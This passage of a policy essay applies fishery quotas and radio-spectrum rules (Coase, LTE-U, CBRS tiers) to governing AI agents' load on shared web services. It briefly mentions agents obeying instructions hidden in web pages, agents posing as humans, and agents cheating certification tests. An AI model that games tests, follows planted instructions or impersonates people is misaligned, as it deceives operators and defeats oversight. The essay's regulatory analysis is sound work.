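Governments usually allocate quota according to past catches, as Iceland did for cod in 1984 (*Assessing the Impact of Policy Changes in the Icelandic Cod Fishery*). This spares existing businesses a sudden loss, but it gives the largest shares to those who fished most heavily. At Maven Central, the same rule would give 83% of the capacity to the busiest 1% of internet addresses. Deployers who expected such a rule would also have a reason to send extra requests to increase their recorded use.

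Shares can become very valuable. According to Mongabay, halibut quota in parts of Alaska cost about $60 a pound in 2017, which made it hard for coastal residents with little access to capital to start fishing. In *Some Facts About Catch Shares*, published by Sustainable Fisheries UW, the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn notes that some people who received large shares became millionaires, stopped fishing and leased their quota to others.

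Ownership also tends to become concentrated. After New England introduced catch shares for bottom-dwelling fish, the number of vessels fell from 601 to 450, and a fifth of the operations took about 85% of the earnings. Quotas may not be the only cause, since Hilborn points out that many fleets were already shrinking. Alaska tries to limit concentration. With few exceptions, only individuals can buy quota there, they cannot lease it out, and each may own only a limited amount. Some other systems require owners to be on board. Hilborn reports that some investors comply by fitting out a cabin as an office and rarely going on deck.

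Tradable quotas for agents could likewise end up with a few large AI companies, and a limit on ownership would work only if operators knew which agents shared a principal. Hilborn mentions another option, in which part of the quota returns to the government each year for auction or reallocation. Expiring shares would suit agents well because new deployers appear all the time. The main argument for permanent fishing rights is that their owners profit if the stock grows, so they have a reason to protect it. That argument doesn't apply to server capacity, which doesn't grow when users spare it.

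### Catches that nobody counts

Many quotas limit how much fish a boat brings ashore, not how much it kills. A skipper with 10 tonnes of quota left may catch 14, keep the most valuable 10 and throw the other four overboard, most of them dead or dying. The recorded catch is 10 tonnes, but the stock has lost nearly 14. Isaksen and Richter note that quotas can increase the incentive to do this. Skippers can also understate their catch or record it as another species.

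Catch-share systems therefore usually require an independent observer on every trip, according to Hilborn, and most charge the vessel for it. An observer costs as much on a small boat as on a large one, so some people with small shares have to sell them.

Operators have a large advantage over fishery managers in measuring use, because a server can log every request automatically. But some requests take more work than others, so an agent with 100 requests left has a reason to use them on the most demanding searches, much as a skipper saves quota for the best fish. An operator can respond by counting each request against the quota according to the work it causes. False identities are a harder problem because even perfect logs do not reveal them.

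### Vessels from outside the system

Quotas also need a boundary. In the late 1970s, many coastal states established zones, usually extending 200 nautical miles from shore, where they can set and enforce fishing limits. Beyond those zones, a vessel answers mainly to its flag state, the country that registers it, and some flag states do little policing. If outsiders take 30% of the safe catch, quota holders must cut their own catch by 30% to save the stock, and they may decide that they would do better outside the quota system.

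But every fishing vessel eventually needs a port. A treaty of 2009 uses this to reach vessels that their flag states ignore. Under the *Agreement on Port State Measures*, which Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 2019, a foreign vessel goes through these steps:

1. The vessel requests entry in advance and supplies the information that the port's government requires.
2. The government must refuse entry if it has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, for example because a regional fisheries organisation has blacklisted the vessel. It may still admit the vessel solely to inspect it and take action at least as effective as a refusal.
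3. If a vessel is already in port, the government must stop it from landing fish or refuelling in certain cases. One is that the vessel has no valid licence. Another is that the government has asked the flag state to confirm that the catch followed regional rules, and the flag state has not done so within a reasonable time.
4. Inspectors examine some vessels and report the results to the flag state and, where appropriate, to other countries.

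The confirmation rule is especially useful because a flag state can no longer protect its vessels by ignoring questions. Vessels in distress can still enter port, and ports must still provide services needed for the crew's safety.

The treaty took effect on 5 June 2016, according to the *Agreement on Port State Measures (PSMA)* page of the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. By September 2026 it had 86 parties representing 110 FAO members, Maritimafrica reported. They include China, the world's largest producer of wild-caught fish (Eco-Business' *Boost for the global fight against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing*). A vessel can still look for a port outside the treaty or one with lax inspectors, and at a meeting in April 2025 the parties discussed difficulties in carrying out the rules, according to FAO's *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing*.

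For agents, the closest equivalent to a port is a service they cannot easily do without, such as a card network or a cloud company. Such a service could ask the provider that signs an agent's requests whether the agent has kept to its limits elsewhere, and refuse the agent if the provider did not answer. This could work against an agent that shops or rents computers. It would do little about the disguised bots that overran kernel.org, because those bots only read public pages.

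### Which agent problems resemble a fishery

Quotas suit some problems with agents much better than others:

| Problem | Setting a safe total | Measuring use | Keeping outsiders out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload of a service with logins | Easy to test | Easy for each account | Feasible, apart from false accounts |
| Overload of a public website | Easy to test | Easy in total, hard for each principal | Hard, because agents can pass for people |
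| Too many contributions to a software project | Trial and error | Hard, because review times vary | Feasible, but the project becomes less open |
| Malicious instructions that spread between agents | Probably impossible | Hard, because the messages look ordinary | Hard, because trusted agents can pass them on |

A quota would also not reduce some of the harms caused by agents' interaction. In the road experiment, the two roads together had ample room, but the agents crowded onto one. A cap on total journeys would have kept some travellers at home but would not have spread the rest across both roads. A quota wouldn't help when agents match each other's prices, because they aren't using up anything that could be rationed.

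The service with logins meets the conditions best, but it is the least like a high-seas fishery because a single owner can set and change the cap without anyone else's agreement. Shared reviewers are a closer match. If the same volunteers check contributions for several open-source projects, each project can cap what it accepts, but an agent that one project rejects can submit its work to another. The projects would have to agree on a joint limit, as fishing nations do when a stock crosses their borders.

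## Exclusive rights or open access under technical rules? Evidence from radio spectrum

A quota limits how much each user takes, but someone still has to decide who gets access. Amazon wants the right to turn away any agent it has not approved. The opposite policy would require a site to admit any agent that follows common technical rules, such as a maximum request rate, regardless of who built it. Radio regulators have tried both exclusion and open access, and in 2015 the United States authorised a band that combines them. Regulators did not design these rules for AI agents, so the comparisons with agents are inferences.

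### Interference depends on the receiver too

A radio receiver tunes in to one band of frequencies and filters out the rest. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, distinguishes two ways a transmitter in a neighbouring band can interfere with it. Some of the transmitter's energy may spill into the receiver's band, or the transmitter may stay within its own band but the receiver's filter is too weak to block its signal.

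Suppose a receiver's intended signal arrives with a strength of 1 and a neighbouring signal with a strength of 1,000. A filter that lets through one part in 10,000 of the neighbouring signal reduces it to 0.1, which does little harm. A cheaper filter that lets through one part in 100 leaves it at 10, ten times as strong as the intended signal. The neighbouring operator could solve the problem by cutting its power to a hundredth, or the receiver's owner could buy the better filter, but physics doesn't determine which of them should pay.

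Regulators have usually put the burden of preventing interference on transmitters, by limiting their emissions and leaving empty "guard bands" between services. This wastes frequencies if receivers are worse at rejecting nearby signals than they need to be. Websites, like receivers, vary in how much they can tolerate. An agent that sends 200 requests a second may crash a volunteer's server but go unnoticed at Amazon.

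### Exclusive licences and Coase's argument

As Werbach (2003) recounts in *Supercommons*, a 1912 US law required radio stations to have licences, but courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the Commerce Department had no power to refuse a licence. Stations then fought over frequencies for several months, until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927. Since then the government has decided what each band is for, set technical limits, and protected licence holders from harmful interference. The episode is evidence against open access without rules, but we can infer little from it about open access under technical rules.

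For decades, officials often held hearings to compare applicants and gave the licence to whoever seemed most deserving. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued for a market instead. The Supreme Court had justified central control by the scarcity of frequencies, but Coase replied that land and labour are also scarce, and people buy and sell them. His more radical claim, as Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, was that owners who could trade their rights would bargain over interference and often agree to put up with some of it. He thought the aim should be "to maximize output" rather than to minimise interference.

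Suppose a station could earn an extra £100,000 a year by raising its power, which would cost a neighbouring station £60,000 in lost listeners. If the neighbour has a right to be free of interference, the first station can buy its consent for £80,000, and both gain £20,000. If the harm were £150,000, the first station would keep its power down. A rule against all interference would give the right result only in the second case. Now suppose the £60,000 of harm falls on 500 small stations, at £120 each. The first station would have to find and persuade all of them, and any one could hold out for more.

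The US regulator, the FCC, at first dismissed Coase's proposal. It held its first auction on 25 July 1994 and sold ten paging licences for $617 million. By the end of 2008 it had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. Hazlett and colleagues consider the auctions a great success but point out that many licences still restrict what their owners may do, so the full market that Coase wanted does not exist. The revenue shows that companies valued the licences, but it isn't evidence that exclusive rights led to the best use of the frequencies.

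### 5G and aircraft altimeters

An exclusive licence is worth less if receivers in neighbouring bands can't filter out the licensee's signals. An aircraft's radio altimeter measures its height by bouncing a faint signal off the ground. Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, and until 2020 satellites and other low-powered users occupied the neighbouring frequencies. In March 2020 the FCC opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to powerful 5G transmitters. This left a gap of 220 megahertz, but many altimeters had filters too weak to block such strong signals across it.

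In October 2020 the aviation standards body RTCA published laboratory tests in which simulated 5G signals made some radio altimeters give wrong readings or none. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) warns that a wrong reading could cause dangerous automatic manoeuvres just before landing, when the pilot has little time to react.

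The carriers had paid for frequencies that they could not fully use. Limits around airports delayed full-power service by more than a year, many airlines had to refit their aircraft, and all 21 licence holders promised to restrain their signals until January 2028. A commenter on the FAA's proposal objected that no systemic interference had occurred. But the restraints were in force, so the lack of accidents doesn't prove that the altimeters would have worked properly without them.

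Congress then ordered another auction, of frequencies even closer to those the altimeters use. The FCC adopted its plan for the sale on 22 July 2026 (Winslow, 2026, *FCC Adopts Plan for C-Band Auction in July 2027*). The new 5G band will end only 60 megahertz below the altimeters' band, and this time both 5G operators and aircraft operators have to make changes. The FCC has cut the power that a 5G transmitter may spill into the altimeters' band to about one two-thousandth of the 2020 limit. Large airliners must have altimeters that tolerate the new signals by 30 December 2030, the day before the new services may start, and most other aircraft with altimeters have until October 2034.

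The FAA based its tolerance standard on what manufacturers thought they could build. The standard includes a safety margin of six decibels, so an altimeter must withstand about four times the strongest signal the FAA expects. When Honeywell's tests suggested that one part of the standard was not feasible, the FAA relaxed that part, which covers frequencies that 5G will not use.

About 58,500 radio altimeters need replacing, according to NBAA's *Government-Industry Collaboration Key to Workable Radio Altimeter Mandate*. The FAA estimates the cost at $4.8–7.1 billion. The auction winners will pay roughly four-fifths of that through rebates to American aircraft owners, while foreign airlines must pay for their own replacements. The arrangement resembles a bargain of the kind Coase described, because those who gain from the stronger signals pay others to tolerate them, but the government had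 to set the terms.

The FCC has sometimes given weak receivers less protection. In the 800 megahertz band, anyone whose receiver falls below a minimum standard loses the right to full protection from interference. FCC (2023) announced that it would consider receivers as well as transmitters, though GAO found a year later that it had not set goals or strategies for doing so. The FCC's technical advisers had suggested "harm claim thresholds", which set the levels of interfering signal that receiver operators should expect. According to TV Tech's *FCC Seeks Comments on Improving Receiver Performance*, these would make it easier to decide who is responsible for fixing a problem, while leaving manufacturers free to design their own receivers.

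### Licence-exempt bands

Nobody can exclude a certified device from the bands that Wi-Fi uses. A manufacturer has each model tested against limits on power and emissions, and then anyone may buy and use one. In exchange, the devices must accept any interference they receive, as Kelley Drye's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices* (2017) explains. Low power keeps that interference tolerable, because a home router's signal is too weak to disrupt devices a few streets away.

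Some of Coase's followers oppose licence-exempt bands, but ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that they misread him and that his reasoning supports both licensed and licence-exempt bands. One reason, as the earlier example of 500 small stations shows, is that bargaining becomes impractical when many parties are involved. Millions of router owners could never negotiate with all their neighbours, so a common rule takes much less effort than a market.

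The FCC's tests don't cover whether a device leaves room for other devices on the same band, according to CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017). Wi-Fi's designers provided for this themselves by making each device listen before it sends. If the channel is busy, the device waits for a random time and tries again.

### LTE-U against Wi-Fi

This custom came under strain when mobile carriers wanted to use Wi-Fi's frequencies for phone traffic. Engineers had designed LTE, the 4G phone standard, for exclusive licences, so an LTE base station transmits on a schedule and does not wait for other devices to finish transmitting. LTE-U, the version for licence-exempt bands, looks for the least-used channel and "backs off" when demand for Wi-Fi rises, according to Microwave Journal's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices, T-Mobile Plans Initial Deployment This Spring*.

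How far a new transmitter backs off strongly affects how much airtime the others keep. Suppose five Wi-Fi networks take turns on a channel, so that each gets 20% of the time. If a sixth network joins and takes turns too, each gets about 17%. If an LTE-U station joins instead and transmits half of the time, each Wi-Fi network is left with 10%, even though both newcomers obey the FCC's power limits.

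Faint signals were also a problem. A non-Wi-Fi signal typically has to be 100 times stronger than a Wi-Fi signal to make a Wi-Fi device wait before transmitting. An LTE-U station and a Wi-Fi network that were far apart could therefore interfere with each other even when both followed their own rules.

Carriers had a motive not to share spectrum fairly with Wi-Fi. New America's *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan* recalls a warning from consumer advocates that carriers could use LTE-U to undermine Wi-Fi and then charge customers for data they had been getting free. Instead of regulating, the FCC encouraged the industry to solve the problem. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade body that certifies Wi-Fi products, held a first workshop on 4 November 2015. It planned to test first at signal strengths that devices readily detect, then at fainter ones.

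Wi-Fi Alliance's *Multi-industry effort completed to ensure fair sharing of spectrum* (2016) announced the finished test plan on 21 September 2016 and reported that dozens of companies from both camps had taken part. New America welcomed the plan but was alarmed by reports of compromises within the industry group. On 22 February 2017 the FCC approved the first two LTE-U devices, one from Ericsson and one from Nokia. A coalition of Wi-Fi supporters said in Next TV's *FCC Approves LTE-U Devices* that both makers had certified that they passed the whole test.

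A voluntary test settled the immediate dispute in less than 16 months. But the makers needed the FCC's approval to sell anything, and the FCC might have regulated if the talks had failed. Without that threat, the carriers would have had less reason to compromise. Passing a laboratory test also doesn't show that Wi-Fi users noticed no difference afterwards.

### A database that assigns channels

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) divides a 150-megahertz band into 15 channels. Pierson Wireless' *NTIA Releases Data Conclusively Showing Steady, Significant Growth in CBRS* describes the service's three tiers of users. The Navy's radars and satellite ground stations have first priority. Companies that bought ten-year priority licences come second. Each licence covers a single county, and together the licences cover up to 70 megahertz. Everyone else can use the remaining spectrum without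 a licence. Several private companies run databases that assign the channels, and these companies exchange records.

Suppose a farm wants to connect its machinery with a CBRS transmitter, without buying a licence. The request goes through these steps:

1. The farm registers the transmitter with a database. The record contains its location and, according to Muller (2024), in *CBRS By the Numbers*, an identity number, the number of its FCC certificate and the direction of its antenna.
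2. The transmitter asks which channels are free nearby.
3. It requests one of them at a certain power. The database checks whether this signal, combined with those of other transmitters, would be too strong for a protected user. If not, it grants the request.
4. The transmitter checks in regularly while it operates, and the database renews its permission each time.
5. If a sensor on the coast detects a naval radar, the database withdraws the permission of transmitters that could disturb it. Each has 60 seconds from the instruction to stop, lower its power or change channel.

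This gives the farm more than a licence-exempt band would, because the database partly coordinates users who don't know each other, but less than an exclusive licence would, because the farm may lose the channel at any time.

The number of active CBRS devices tripled in just over three years, from about 130,000 to 400,403, according to *Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data from April 2021 to July 2024* (2024) by NTIA, the agency that manages the US government's own frequencies. Of those devices, 71% used only the free tier, and two-thirds were in rural areas. By July 2024, 41% of counties were using all 15 channels.

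The risk of interruption doesn't seem to have deterred users. In 2023 they added 46,583 devices in counties affected by the naval protection areas and 31,482 elsewhere, although the difference may partly reflect the large populations on the coasts. Overall growth slowed, from 95,692 devices added in 2022 to 78,058 in 2023. NTIA counted devices and did not measure interference with radars, so its figures don't prove that the system protects existing users, although NCTA (2023), the cable industry's trade association, cited earlier ones as proof that it does.

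The free tier's future is also uncertain. Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* that the band's supporters fear higher power limits or an auction. Higher limits could help a large carrier cover a city with fewer transmitters, but they could also drown out the farm's signal.

### What agents could borrow from radio

Before an agent is released, testers could check whether it identifies itself, keeps to a request limit and stops when a server is overloaded, much as they check routers. xAI's search service, which kept requesting missing pages, would do badly on such a test. The LTE-U dispute suggests that the test should include agents from other developers, since a design can meet its own standards for sharing and still crowd out a different one. The test should also include large groups of agents, because some faults do little harm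 until many agents share them, as in the road experiment.

Just as Wi-Fi devices listen before sending, an agent can obey a busy server's Retry-After instruction and then add a random delay. This requires no identity checks or permission. But the Wi-Fi rule works because nearly every device has it built in. An agent that waits while others don't will get less done, so a few large developers would have to adopt the rule together, or operators would have to slow down agents that ignore it.

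Site operators could have duties as well. Suppose public websites were expected to handle a published threshold of five requests a second from any one agent. If an agent sent three and the site failed, the site's operator would bear the loss. If it sent 50, the agent's developer or deployer would pay. This would stop operators from using their own weak defences as a reason to ban agents. However, like any limit per agent, the threshold would leave the combined load uncapped, as Wi-Fi does, whereas the CBRS database caps it.

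Requiring minimum defences would be hard on volunteers who run websites. The altimeter rebates suggest that large agent companies could help pay for the upgrades their traffic makes necessary. Agents are also receivers, and when one obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, the fault lies partly with the person who planted the text and partly in the filter's failure to block it. A developer whose agent falls below a minimum standard could lose the right to compensation for the damage, like the owner of a poor receiver in the 800 megahertz band.

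A busy website could also copy the three tiers:

| Tier | In the CBRS band | On a busy website |
|---|---|---|
| First | Naval radars and satellite ground stations | Human visitors |
| Second | Holders of priority licences | Agents whose deployers pay for a guaranteed request rate |
| Third | Everyone else with a certified device | Other agents that pass the tests |

When many people arrived at once, as they did at Wikipedia after Jimmy Carter's death, the site would withdraw permission from the third tier first. The top tier is the weak point because a site often can't tell whether a visitor is a person, whereas sensors can recognise a radar. An agent that posed as a person would therefore get top-tier treatment.

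One site can run such a system by itself. A database shared between operators would make more sense where several of them use the same scarce resource, such as code reviewers.

Coase's reasoning also helps decide when exclusion makes sense. Amazon and a large AI company can negotiate, although Amazon may hold out because it sells a rival assistant. But if 1,000 developers each needed terms with a million websites, they would need a billion agreements. Common technical rules can govern ordinary reading with far less negotiation. For payments, where one action can do serious damage, limiting an agent's request rate offers no protection, so the operator has a stronger claim to refuse agents it doesn't trust.

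### Where agents differ from radios

A radio seldom changes its behaviour after certification, but an agent may change when its developer updates the model, when its deployer gives it a new tool, or when it reads a new instruction. A certificate issued last month may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves now. An agent may also try to cheat a test, as OpenAI's agents did, which a router does not do. Certificates for agents would have to lapse after major changes, and testers would need to make unannounced checks on agents in ordinary use.

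A developer can correct every copy of a hosted agent in a day, whereas replacing the altimeters will take until 2034.

Radio signals also fade with distance, so a power limit confines most interference to the area nearby. An agent can reach a website equally well from anywhere, so a limit on each agent does not stop agents around the world from using the same site. This difference weakens Wi-Fi's success as evidence for open access to websites.

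Interference normally stops when the transmitter does, and a database can withdraw a channel within a minute. But withdrawing an agent's permission doesn't restore a deleted file or recover stolen data.

Radios are easier to regulate than AI agents because manufacturers have to make, ship and sell them, which gives officials several chances to stop an uncertified device. Anyone can download an open AI model and build an agent at home. Websites also run on servers that their owners pay for, whereas no company created the radio spectrum. An owner required to admit every certified agent could therefore reasonably ask to be paid for what the duty takes, a claim nobody has when a band is licence-exempt.
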